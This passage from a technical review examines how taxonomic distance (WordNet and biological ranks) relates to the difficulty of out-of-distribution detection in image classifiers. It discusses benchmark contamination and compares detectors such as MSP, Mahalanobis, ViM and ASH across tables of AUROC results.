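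Better features do not guarantee a closer match with WordNet. The two VGG networks are old and only moderately accurate, but they had the highest correlations. Among the convolutional networks, accuracy was slightly negatively correlated with the match. Filus and Domańska report that larger networks tend to match WordNet better, especially among transformers, but ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers all scored between 0.26 and 0.27. The type of network therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size, and a taxonomic ranking may suit one classifier better than another.

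The nearest neighbours of individual classes show where WordNet and the networks differ.

| Class | Nearest in WordNet | Nearest in ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger shark | hammerhead, white shark, electric ray | white shark, hammerhead, scuba diver |
| Alp | volcano, promontory, cliff | valley, ski, mountain bike |
| Sleeping bag | mailbag, backpack, purse | mountain tent, stretcher, studio couch |
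| Ski | lighter, pick, remote control | snowmobile, alp, ski mask |

Taxonomic and visual distance agree fairly well on sharks and mountains but hardly at all on sleeping bags and skis. Scuba divers are visually close to sharks, and alps to skis, presumably because the same photographs often show both. The WordNet neighbours of "ski" are also semantically odd, probably partly because path length makes artifacts with few levels above them look close to one another. Deselaers and Ferrari had noticed a related problem with man-made objects. The categories that a single typical image represented worst were mostly objects defined by their function, such as grates, which vary widely in appearance.

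*Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (Lu, 2015) compared WordNet distances with distances in the outputs of GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network, and found the same mixture of agreement and disagreement. By both measures, the closest classes to "Egyptian cat" were mostly other cats. For "mushroom", the network's closest classes were other fungi, such as bolete and agaric, while WordNet's were vegetables, such as cucumber and artichoke. WordNet defines this sense of "mushroom" as an edible part of a fungus, so its neighbours are foods. If mushroom were an ID class and agaric an outlier, a path-length ranking could place agaric much further away than it is in the network's outputs.

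Large groups of related classes may account for much of the overall correlation. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, found that ImageNet's dog breeds form a visible block of high similarity both in WordNet and in a trained network. A network that separated dogs, other animals and artifacts but learned nothing about distances within each group would still correlate somewhat with WordNet. The correlation over all pairs is therefore weak evidence about finer rankings, such as whether an unfamiliar dog breed is nearer to the training classes than an unfamiliar cat is.

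The match with WordNet also changes during training. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2026) trained six networks on Mini-ImageNet for 400 epochs (passes through the training data). The match rose quickly in roughly the first 25 epochs and then mostly declined slightly, while accuracy kept improving substantially for 50 to 100 epochs. The networks' confusions followed a similar course, as early ones often involved unrelated classes, later ones mostly involved similar classes, and many of the last ones came from atypical photographs or wrong labels.

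Filus and Żarski suggest two reasons for the decline. Networks may learn relations that WordNet's tree leaves out, such as one thing containing another, or they may push similar classes apart to reduce mistakes. The second reason would affect outliers differently, because training pushes beagles away from poodles if both are ID classes, but no training example pushes an unfamiliar breed away from either. Similarity between ID classes may therefore understate how close an outlier class is to its relatives in the training set. These experiments cannot test this with the final-layer weights, because an outlier class has no weight vector.

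*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus et al., 2025) adds that errors follow a network's learned class similarities more closely in networks with high "semantic depth". This supports using learned similarity to predict mistakes, but it doesn't show that WordNet could replace learned similarity.

### When similar colours are easier to detect

The argument requires taxonomic distance to predict the kind of visual distance that affects detection. Brust and Denzler's visual measures correlated with confusion at only 0.21, so raw appearance is not a strong predictor of a network's mistakes. In an experiment with medical and industrial images, greater visual similarity sometimes made detection easier.

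Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They tested whether detectors flagged photographs that contained these artefacts. Lesions are reddish brown on average, so the researchers treated red ink as similar to the region the classifier should rely on, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. The AUROC of a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, whereas red ink should have been the hardest to detect if similarity made detection harder.

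The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. People are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching. Anthony and colleagues consider the effect in detectors analogous, but explain it in terms of the statistics of network features.

The effect appeared in most of the 40 detectors tested, though its size varied widely. The AUROCs below are for KNN, ReAct and DICE on a ResNet-18. KNN is feature-based, while ReAct and DICE use the network's outputs. DICE ignores the less important weights in the last layer.

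| Artefact | KNN, similar colour | KNN, dissimilar | ReAct, similar colour | ReAct, dissimilar | DICE, similar colour | DICE, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink on skin | 85.7% | 70.1% | 64.2% | 59.5% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| Colour charts on skin images | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.4% | 51.3% | 59.1% | 57.0% |
| Ink on pills | 93.3% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 80.0% | 87.6% | 82.6% |
| Ink on metal nuts | 71.0% | 36.9% | 59.4% | 45.9% | 63.5% | 49.0% |

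The results for pills and nuts come from only 18 and 16 artefact images, so the large differences for nuts are imprecise. In the two skin tests, feature-based detectors lost 7.1 points on average when the colour was dissimilar, while detectors that use the network's outputs or final features lost 1.5. However, DICE did slightly better on dissimilar ink, and a detector that measures how well a generative model reconstructs an image showed no loss on any of the skin tests.

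Two controls make it unlikely that other differences between the photographs explain the effect. In the first, the researchers recoloured the charts but kept their texture, and most detectors still did better when the chart's colour was close to a lesion's.

The other control changed the region itself. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart is bright, and pasted small squares of varying brightness onto the test images. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts and trained new networks, the pattern reversed, and the AUROC was 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the squares stayed the same while the appearance of the heart changed.

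The likely explanation lies in how detectors weight features. The squared Mahalanobis distance can be written as

d² = δ₁² / λ₁ + δ₂² / λ₂ + …,

where δ is how far an image lies from the training mean along one direction in feature space, and λ is how much the training images vary along that direction. A shift of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance if the variance is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 9. Anthony and colleagues found that the directions most sensitive to the artefacts' colour tended to be those along which the training images varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.47. A large change in colour can therefore add little to the distance. When they removed the five most colour-sensitive directions, the gap between similar and dissimilar colours shrank for several feature-based detectors.

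The same discounting could also affect new classes that differ from the ID classes mainly along directions in which the training images vary widely. This might help explain why the Mahalanobis detector in the full-spectrum benchmark did worse on the corrupted copy of CIFAR-100 than on the original, although the corrupted images looked less like the training data.

But the experiments do not refute the premise that visually distant outlier classes are easier to detect on average. Most of them add an artefact to an image that still shows a familiar object, and the paper's new "classes" are ink defects on pills and nuts. They also compare the colour of one patch with one region, rather than a whole image with the training images. The effect appeared only for artefacts that were hard to detect. Colour charts that covered 10% or more of an image gave a high AUROC whatever their colour, so the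 researchers left them out. Visual distance is therefore least dependable as a guide to difficulty among near outliers, which detectors also miss most often.

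## Outlier classes that the taxonomy misplaces

Taxonomy and appearance are only weakly linked on average, so an individual class's position in WordNet can be badly misleading. Some misplaced classes only make a ranking less accurate, but others aren't valid outliers, because their images show ID objects that a detector is right to accept. Yang and colleagues encountered both problems when they built ImageNet-OOD, a set of outliers for ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, measured how often ID objects appear in older outlier sets. The table groups examples from both papers by cause.

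| Cause | Outlier label | ID class |
|---|---|---|
| Distant nodes share the same photographs | aqualung, basin | scuba diver, lakeside |
| One class contains the other | frozen dessert, pastry dough | ice cream, dough |
| WordNet lacks a link | herbivore, police dog | cattle, German shepherd |
| People cannot reliably tell the classes apart | viola | violin |

Containment is the easiest cause to find automatically, because WordNet's links record it. It particularly distorts a ranking by minimum path, because a parent or child of an ID class is only one link away, closer than any sister, and so ranks as the nearest possible outlier. A good detector will accept many of its images as ID, which makes near outliers look harder to detect than they are.

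A filter based on WordNet links misses overlapping classes that WordNet doesn't link. WordNet sorts living things partly by biology and partly by everyday categories, and it doesn't always link the two. "Herbivore" is not an ancestor of "cattle", although images of herbivores include cattle. "Police dog" is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of any breed, but its photographs mostly show German shepherds.

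WordNet places "aqualung" far from "scuba diver" because one is a breathing apparatus and the other is a person, but nearly all photographs under either label show a diver wearing the apparatus. C-OOD, another benchmark drawn from ImageNet-21K, lists "basin" as an outlier, although many basin images could equally be labelled "lakeside", which is an ID class. Brust and Denzler's pairs of forests and forest animals are a milder example of this mismatch between taxonomy and image content. Such classes make far outliers look harder to detect, which narrows the measured gap between near and far outliers, whereas containment widens it.

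The taxonomy is right about violas, but the image labels are doubtful. Violas and violins look almost identical unless a labeller can compare their sizes side by side, so some images labelled "viola" probably show violins, which probably makes the class an unfair test. Other pairs are very hard for a detector without being ambiguous. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer, and it accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the networks often confused with the ID class "sea lion". A transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of the same photographs "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion", so the fur seal is a fair test.

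### A cat shown to a dog-and-vehicle classifier

Suppose a classifier trained on only two classes, dog and vehicle, receives an image of a cat. By the usual definition, the cat is an outlier because "cat" is not a training label. But training did not require the network to separate dogs from other animals. It may have learned a boundary between animals and vehicles, in which case the cat is an unfamiliar kind of animal. Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift", in which the label is new but the image falls within a category that the classifier already separates from the rest.

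Whether the cat is new thus depends on the boundary the network learned, which WordNet doesn't record. The network might have separated fur from metal, or wheels from legs, and neither distinction matches a node in the tree. To decide, Yang and colleagues assume the most general boundary that WordNet allows. They find the common ancestors of the ID classes and replace each ID class with a node one level below such an ancestor, so anything under that node no longer counts as new.

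On the toy tree from earlier, beagle and poodle meet at dog, so both stay unchanged. Robin meets the dogs at animal and becomes "bird". Violin meets the other classes only at entity, so it becomes "artifact", which removes viola from the test because viola is also an artifact. The outliers terrier and fish remain in the test. The rule removes outliers from branches where ID classes are sparse, but not where they are dense.

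This leniency makes sense when testing whether detectors notice new classes, but it suits failure detection less well. If the classifier labels a cat "dog", the answer is still wrong, and a user who relies on that label would want a warning.

### Filtering ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues started from the roughly 11,000 classes of ImageNet-21K-P and narrowed them down in several steps. The order here follows the paper's appendix. (Its main text places the boundary rule before the manual selection.)

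1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes, all their ancestors and descendants, and everything under "organism". This left 5,074 classes.
2. Comparing each of these with all 1,000 ID classes would have taken over five million comparisons. They therefore kept only sisters of ID classes, which left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs to compare.
3. They looked at example images for these pairs and selected 1,000 classes that a person could distinguish from the corresponding ID class.
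4. They applied the boundary rule to the selected classes.
5. They examined the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet's validation images in a ResNet-50's features, and discarded misleading classes and images.

The manual selection took 20 hours and a final review took six. The result has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Comparing only sister classes saved a lot of work, but it assumed that classes from separate branches would rarely be confused. The aqualung is an exception, and only the final check of image features, which covered 1,000 images, caught it. If every class began with 50 images, 637 classes would have 31,850, only 43 more than the final number, so the cleaning removed far more whole classes than single images. Some photographs therefore probably still contain an ID object in the background. For example, the outliers include paella and fried eggs, which people often photograph on a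 plate, and "plate" is an ImageNet-1K class.

As described, the sister rule also places every ImageNet-OOD outlier two links from an ID class, so all 637 classes have the same minimum path length. Differences in difficulty among them must come from something other than path length. This makes the dataset a good control for comparing detectors, but it cannot be used to test whether more distant outliers are easier to detect.

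Removing organisms avoided the herbivore problem, but it also removed the outliers most closely related to the animals that make up about 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. The remaining outliers are mainly tools, vehicles, clothing, buildings and food. Yang and colleagues describe the dataset as being as diverse as ImageNet-1K, which is hard to accept without the animals. The two classes that Bitterwolf and colleagues' transformer missed most often were both animals, the fur seal and the cat-faced spider. The removal was also incomplete, because the final list has nine kinds of people, including astronauts and nurses, and WordNet places people under "organism".

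### ID objects in older outlier sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues used a stricter test for contamination, counting an image as ID if any object from the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes was visible, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of twelve outlier sets and ignored the unclear ones, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

| Outlier set | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|
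| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, Easy | 53.4% |
| SSB, Hard | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% |
| 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360 classes from an earlier ImageNet release | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| Textures, with four overlapping classes removed | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and the ID class "hay". The rest comes from ID objects that happen to appear in the images. Photographs of table knives also show plates, and the "striped" class in Textures often shows zebra stripes.

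The strict definition is open to objection. In one image, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges. The transformer recognised the oranges, an ID class, with confidence above the threshold. A ResNet-50 called the animal a squirrel monkey with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the image. Bitterwolf and colleagues reasonably object to rewarding the weaker network, but a user might still want a warning about the flying fox. Neither definition gives a single correct answer for an image with one familiar and one unfamiliar object.

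Because of contamination, an ideal detector would score lower on the Easy set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark than on the Hard set. Such a detector would rank every clean outlier below every ID image and score the contaminated images like ordinary ID images. Its AUROC would be 1 − c/2, where c is the contaminated share of the outlier set, which gives 73.3% on Easy and 79.2% on Hard. The maximum logit of a ResNet-50 scored 78.7% on Easy in 2021. To exceed the ideal detector's score, it must have given low scores to many images that contain ID objects.

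Contamination may also have hidden part of the effect of distance. If the contaminated images in both sets had an AUROC of 65%, the maximum logit's results would imply about 94% for the clean Easy images and 78% for the clean Hard ones, a gap of 16 points instead of the reported 6. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed 65%. If the figure were 72% on Easy, where ID objects may more often be in the background, and 60% on Hard, the gap would be less than 5 points. Measuring the actual gap would require testing on cleaned versions of both sets.

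The same problem affects the ImageNet groups in OpenOOD v1.5, which are based on detector results. The benchmark classes SSB-hard as near-OOD, and iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, the two cleanest sets in the survey, as far-OOD, so the grouping may partly reflect contamination.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how detectors performed on the same images before and after removing those with ID objects. With a vision transformer, the FPR@95 on Species fell by 25.6 points for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Contamination had made both detectors look worse than they were and hidden part of the difference between them.

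They then built their own clean set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), and checked each of its 5,879 images. Of its 64 classes, 35 come from Species and the rest from food, scene and object collections and the web. They left out doubtful cases. An ImageNet label can list several synonyms, and an image that fits any of them counts as ID. One label gives the Latin name of the Bornean orangutan but also lists "orangutan" as a synonym, so they excluded Sumatran orangutans.

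Detectors rank differently on NINCO than on the older sets. For one transformer, ViM had been the best method, but the Mahalanobis distance overtook it, and a variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, rose from sixth place to second. Among networks scored with the MSP, a ConvNeXt overtook transformers pretrained with CLIP. These comparisons use different images, so they don't isolate the effect of contamination as the before-and-after test does. NINCO's classes were also chosen to be difficult, and changing the classes can reorder detectors even without any cleaning.

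Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise, stripes and plain colours. These have no place in a taxonomy, are far from every ID class and should be trivial to reject. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, the MSP rejected every plain black, white and grey image, while ViM and the Mahalanobis distance, which both do well on photographs, accepted all of them.

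### New classes against new styles

Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD to test whether detectors respond more to a new class or to a new style. They compared it with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. For each image, they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained without labels on a separate photo collection. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets of images at similar distances and calculated how well a ResNet-50's scores separated each subset from ImageNet-1K.

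In both datasets, images at a greater distance were easier to detect, which supports the premise that visual distance helps detection. But at similar distances, three newer detectors flagged the restyled images more readily than the new classes. One was Energy, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and the others were ViM and ReAct. The researchers fitted a line to each dataset,

AUROC = α + β · distance.

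For Energy, the 95% interval for α was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. For the MSP, the two intervals overlapped. This comparison is slightly limited because α is the fitted AUROC at distance zero, and the difference in α equals the gap at other distances only if the two fitted lines have the same slope.

A second test used networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so its scores should not separate one set of images from another. As expected, detection of ImageNet-OOD images was near chance (50%), but the detectors flagged blurred ImageNet photographs as outliers and rated noisy ones as more ID-like than the originals. The scores evidently depend on simple image statistics even before training.

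The researchers then compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O contains new classes from a different photo collection, while ImageNet-OOD comes from the same collection as the ID images. The last column uses the restyled images of ImageNet-R as the ID set, so a detector that responds only to class should stay above 50%.

| Detector (2023) | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, with ImageNet-R as ID |
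|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

ASH-B scores 5.5 points above the MSP on OpenImage-O but 0.3 below it on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's 4.3-point lead disappears, and the largest gain over the MSP on ImageNet-OOD is 0.9 points. Remaining contamination can't explain this. If a share c of the outliers scored like ID images under both detectors, the gap between them would shrink only by the factor 1 − c, so even 20% contamination would leave ViM about 3.4 points ahead. Yang and colleagues inspected the images and offer a better explanation. ViM tends to flag pictures that resemble textures and ASH-B flags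 pictures with text, and they found more such pictures in OpenImage-O.

In the last column every detector, including the MSP, is below chance, which means it usually rates a photograph of a new class as more familiar than a drawing of a known one. In practice, with thresholds that reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, the MSP also rejects 41.9% of the ImageNet-R images that the classifier labels correctly, and ViM rejects 68.8%.

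The finding that newer detectors barely help is limited to 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC of a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K from 87.2% to 95.0%, but lowered that of a ResNet-50 from 81.5% to 75.8%. Exposure to some of the outlier classes during pretraining doesn't seem to explain the transformer's gain, because they found no substantial difference between classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and classes that don't. However, NINCO's images come from other collections, so part of the gain may reflect image style.

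### The dispute since 2025

Later researchers disagree about whether responding to new styles is a fault. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues follow the usual convention of counting restyled images of known classes as ID. Noda and colleagues cite the greater sensitivity to covariate shift as a reason to draw ID and outlier classes from the same dataset, as ImageNet-X does.

By contrast, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make a network's results unreliable. It tunes its detectors on new classes, tests them on changed images of familiar classes, and presents the good results as a benefit. Yang and colleagues criticised roughly this behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also aims to detect both kinds of shift and includes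 ImageNet-R among the images to flag. Flagging a cartoon of a dog can therefore raise a detector's score in one paper and lower it in another.

Detectors that adjust a network's activations seem to vary in their sensitivity to style. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts restyled and corrupted images as ID in one of its ImageNet tests, and a version of ASH did best on that test. This fits the 2023 table, where ASH-B came closest to the MSP in the last column, but the two papers use different versions of ASH and different tests.

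In the most direct follow-up, Li and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet-OOD to test how well any feature-based detector could do. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID images and outliers, whereas real detectors don't have the outliers to learn from. With features from two convolutional networks and two transformers, the classifier still couldn't cleanly separate the harder outlier sets from the ID images. They attribute the remaining error to features that don't distinguish the classes, but some of it may instead come from contamination, because no detector can separate outliers from ID images when both show the same ID objects.

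They also found that detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten points on average when they kept only the feature directions most useful for a given outlier set. But the useful directions differed between sets. For one transformer, keeping only the 32 directions that best separated ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Tuning a detector on new classes in a familiar style may therefore weaken it against textures and plants, even though a taxonomy would rank many of those as more distant outliers.

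## Species and other fine-grained classes

WordNet mixes biology with everyday categories, whereas biologists group species by common descent. They assign each one to a genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom, so researchers can grade an unknown species by the lowest rank it shares with a known one. (The rank called "class", which covers groups like birds and insects, is unrelated to a classifier's classes.)

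Suppose the American crow is the only species in the training set. The common raven belongs to the same genus, one step up the taxonomic tree. The blue jay belongs to the same family, two steps up, and the house sparrow to the same order, three steps up. The mallard belongs only to the same class, birds, four steps up.

This tree avoids the uneven depth that distorts WordNet distances, because every species lies seven links below the root. If the closest common ancestor of two species is h links above them, the path between them has 2h links and their Wu-Palmer similarity is (7 − h)/7. Ancestor height, path length and Wu-Palmer similarity therefore all rank pairs of species in the same order. But a link doesn't represent a fixed amount of difference, because biologists decide how broadly to define a genus or family, and their conventions vary between groups.

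Unknown species are common in practice. *Open-Insect* (2025), a benchmark for recognising new insect species, reports that the Catalogue of Life lists over 2 million species, but only 65% have a record in GBIF, the main international collection of sightings and specimens. Many models are also trained only on species from a regional checklist, so even a well-documented species falls outside the training classes if it turns up in a new region.

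### Close relatives and look-alikes

Descent and appearance often agree, as they do for crows and ravens, but there are several well-known reasons why they may not.

| Pair | Lowest shared rank | Steps | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barn swallow, common swift | class | 4 | similar, because both evolved long, narrow wings for catching insects in flight |
| Hoverfly, wasp | class | 4 | similar, because the harmless fly mimics the wasp's stripes |
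| Male mallard, female mallard | species | 0 | different plumage |
| Monarch caterpillar, monarch butterfly | species | 0 | almost nothing in common |

If the swallow is an ID class and the swift is an outlier, the taxonomy grades the swift as fairly distant, although a detector may easily miss it because the two birds look alike. Conversely, a monarch caterpillar looks unlike anything in a training set that shows only adult monarchs, but a detector that flags it is wrong, because the species is known.

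In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that taxonomic distance correlates with visual difference. They note that sex and age, among other factors, can weaken this correlation.

### Birds and insects graded by rank

Lang and colleagues built their test from iNat2021, which has 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. They graded each outlier species by its distance to the nearest training species, rather than by a sum of distances as in the ImageNet part of SSB.

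| Steps | Lowest shared rank | Outlier species, bird test | Outlier species, insect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | genus | 297 | 505 |
| 2 | family | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | order | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | class | 94 | 88 |
| 5 | phylum | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | kingdom | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | none (plants and fungi) | 4,607 | 4,587 |

*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* held out species up to four steps away from the training set. The procedure, described in its supplement, worked down from the top of the tree and usually drew one-fifth of the groups at each level at random. A sister group always stayed in the training set, so each outlier had a relative at exactly the intended distance. Every network was trained from scratch, so none had earlier exposure to the outlier species.

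The nearest outliers were hard to detect. With the maximum logit of a single ResNet-50, the AUROC for species one step away was 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. The insect networks were more accurate on their own species than the bird networks were on theirs (82.9% against 67.4%), which fits the link between accuracy and detection that Vaze and colleagues found on ImageNet.

Detection generally improved with distance. In another experiment on birds, they trained networks on genus labels instead of species labels and got an AUROC of 76.0% for outliers two steps away. Networks trained on species labels did even better, so their AUROC must have risen by at least 8 points between one step and two, more than the 6-point gap between Easy and Hard in the ImageNet part of SSB. Biological rank combined with the minimum rule therefore seems to predict difficulty better than summed WordNet distance,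 though the images and networks also differ.

Plants and fungi, the most distant groups, were the exception, as they were harder to detect than animals six steps away. Lang and colleagues suggest that the networks were exposed to plants during training, because plants often appear behind the birds and insects in the training photographs. Contamination may also make detection harder in the insect test, since a photograph of a flower can include a bee.

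The best detector also changed with distance. Lang and colleagues compared three detectors, each computed from five networks: the maximum logit, the disagreement among the networks, and the distance to the nearest training image in feature space.

| Score | Birds, 1 step | Insects, 1 step | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 70.1% | 78.0% | best up to 6 steps |
| Disagreement | 67.0% | 74.6% | best at 7 steps |
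| Nearest neighbour | 64.1% | 72.6% | worst at 7 steps |

A test that used only plants as outliers for birds would therefore have favoured the disagreement score, which is the wrong choice for finding new bird species.

### Training with the taxonomy

A network that knows about genera and families might be expected to notice an unfamiliar member of one. Lang and colleagues tested this by adding separate output layers that predict the higher ranks. If L₀ is the classification loss for species and L₁, L₂ and so on are the losses for the higher ranks, "hierarchy-supportive" training minimises

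L₀ + L₁ + L₂ + …

They also tried the reverse, "hierarchy-adversarial" training, which uses

L₀ − λ(L₁ + L₂ + …),

where λ controls the strength of the penalty. The added output layers still learn to predict the higher ranks, but training reverses the sign of their gradient before it reaches the rest of the network. The features therefore become less useful for telling genera and families apart. The hope is that the network will rely on details specific to each species instead of features shared by a whole genus, which an unknown relative would also have.

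| Training | Birds: accuracy | Birds: AUROC, 1 step | Insects: accuracy | Insects: AUROC, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 67.4% | 68.0% | 82.9% | 75.3% |
| Hierarchy-supportive | 66.6% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 76.6% |
| Hierarchy-adversarial | 67.6% | 69.9% | 82.7% | 76.6% |

Lang and colleagues conclude that supportive training has little effect on the nearest outliers and that adversarial training helps. The AUROCs support only a weaker claim, because both kinds of training beat species labels alone by one to two points and tie with each other on insects. Adversarial training has a clearer lead on birds in the area under the precision-recall curve, with 69.1% against 65.9% for supportive training and 64.8% for species labels alone.

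Measurements inside the network fit their explanation better. In the bird networks, adversarial training moved the average features of an outlier species away from those of its closest relatives in the training set, while supportive training moved them closer. But adversarial training also made distant outliers harder to detect, whereas supportive training could make them easier to detect. Which method is better therefore depends on the outliers the user expects.

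Whether a hierarchy helps with near outliers is disputed. *Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy for Fine-Grained Open-Set Detection* argues for using one, on the grounds that modelling how classes depend on one another in the hierarchy should help a network recognise the subtle differences between them.

### Groups based on location and monitoring needs

Other biological benchmarks define "near" and "far" to suit a particular application. *COOD* (Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2024) tests a classifier for 972 kinds of vertebrate found in Norway. The near outliers are vertebrates from elsewhere, the intermediate ones are Norwegian organisms other than vertebrates, and the far ones are ImageNet photographs without organisms.

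This matches what a Norwegian app might receive, but the near group is very broad. A foreign gull may share a genus with a Norwegian one, while a crocodile shares only its phylum with any bird or mammal. Almost everything from one to five steps in Lang and colleagues' grading would count as near.

COOD combines 19 scores using a random forest (a large set of decision trees) trained on labelled ID and outlier images. One score is the distance in the taxonomic tree between two predicted species, one from the classifier's output and the other from the 30 most similar training images. If one prediction is a plant and the other a bird, the image is probably an outlier.

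For a classifier of 8,142 iNaturalist species, the combination raised the share of ImageNet outliers detected from 54.3% to 83.3%, with a threshold that rejects 1% of ID images. Much of this gain may come from training on outlier images, which most of the individual scores don't use. The scores that Hogeweg and colleagues name as contributing most are mainly forms of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and distances to similar images, not the taxonomic distance.

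*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) divides the 92 categories of a plankton collection from Daya Bay, in southern China, according to what people monitoring the water need to find.

| Group | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 54 | jellyfish, which can clog the cooling systems of power stations |
| Near | 26 | hydroids, ostracods (small crustaceans), some larvae |
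| Far | 12 | bubbles, particles, body fragments |

The near categories resemble the ID ones in form or ecology but are rarer or less important to monitor, so the grading does not directly depend on shared taxonomic rank. A larva may belong to the same species as an adult in the ID group, which makes the taxonomic distance between them zero. The far group is even harder to place in a taxonomy, because it includes bubbles, which have no taxonomic position, and body fragments, which could come from an ID species.

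All 92 categories come from the same collection, which has the practical advantage of limiting differences in image style. Han and colleagues also added ordinary datasets, such as house numbers and textures, as a separate far group. Of the 22 detectors they tested, ViM was clearly the best, especially on far outliers. However, they report each detector's result with whichever network suited it best, which favours detectors whose performance varies a lot between networks.

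### Wildlife chosen for its appearance

Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers on Africa's "Big Five" (buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino), which often come into conflict with people. They chose six other animals as outliers, mostly because these could look like one of the five in a camera-trap photograph. The last column of the table below adds each outlier's closest relative in the training set.

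| Outlier | Resembles | Rank they share | Closest relative among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | leopard (coat) | family | leopard and lion (family) |
| Wildebeest | buffalo (body shape) | family | buffalo (family) |
| Impala | lion (body shape) | class | buffalo (family) |
| Giraffe | leopard (coat) | class | buffalo (order) |
| Hippo | rhino (body shape) | class | buffalo (order) |
| Zebra | none given, but often appears with elephants | class (with the elephant) | rhino (order) |

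Only the cheetah and the wildebeest have a look-alike that is also a closest relative. Ranking by kinship would put the giraffe among the more distant outliers and compare it with the buffalo, although its coat may make it look like a leopard. But these resemblances are the researchers' judgements, and their AUROCs pool all six animals, so the experiment doesn't show whether look-alikes are harder to detect than relatives.

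The choice of network strongly affected the pooled results. With the MSP, the AUROC was 74.4% for features from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, but 52.3% for features from SpeciesNet, a network trained on over 60 million wildlife images. Prior exposure to the six outlier species probably does not explain the gap, because SpeciesNet covers about 2,000 kinds of animal and was very probably trained on all six.

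In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues tested two classifiers, one for African animals and one for animals found in Sweden, on nearly the same outliers, including zebras, giraffes, baboons and many kinds of antelope.

| Detector (2025) | African classifier | Swedish classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| ViM | 93.5% | 94.3% |
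| NNGuide | 92.9% | 97.8% |
| PostMax | 94.2% | 80.6% |

Some African animals are taxonomically close to the Swedish classifier's training classes. The Swedish training set includes horses, which share a genus with zebras, whereas the closest relative of zebras in the African set is the rhino, which shares only their order. Antelopes are equally close to both sets, since cattle, buffalo and wildebeest all belong to their family.

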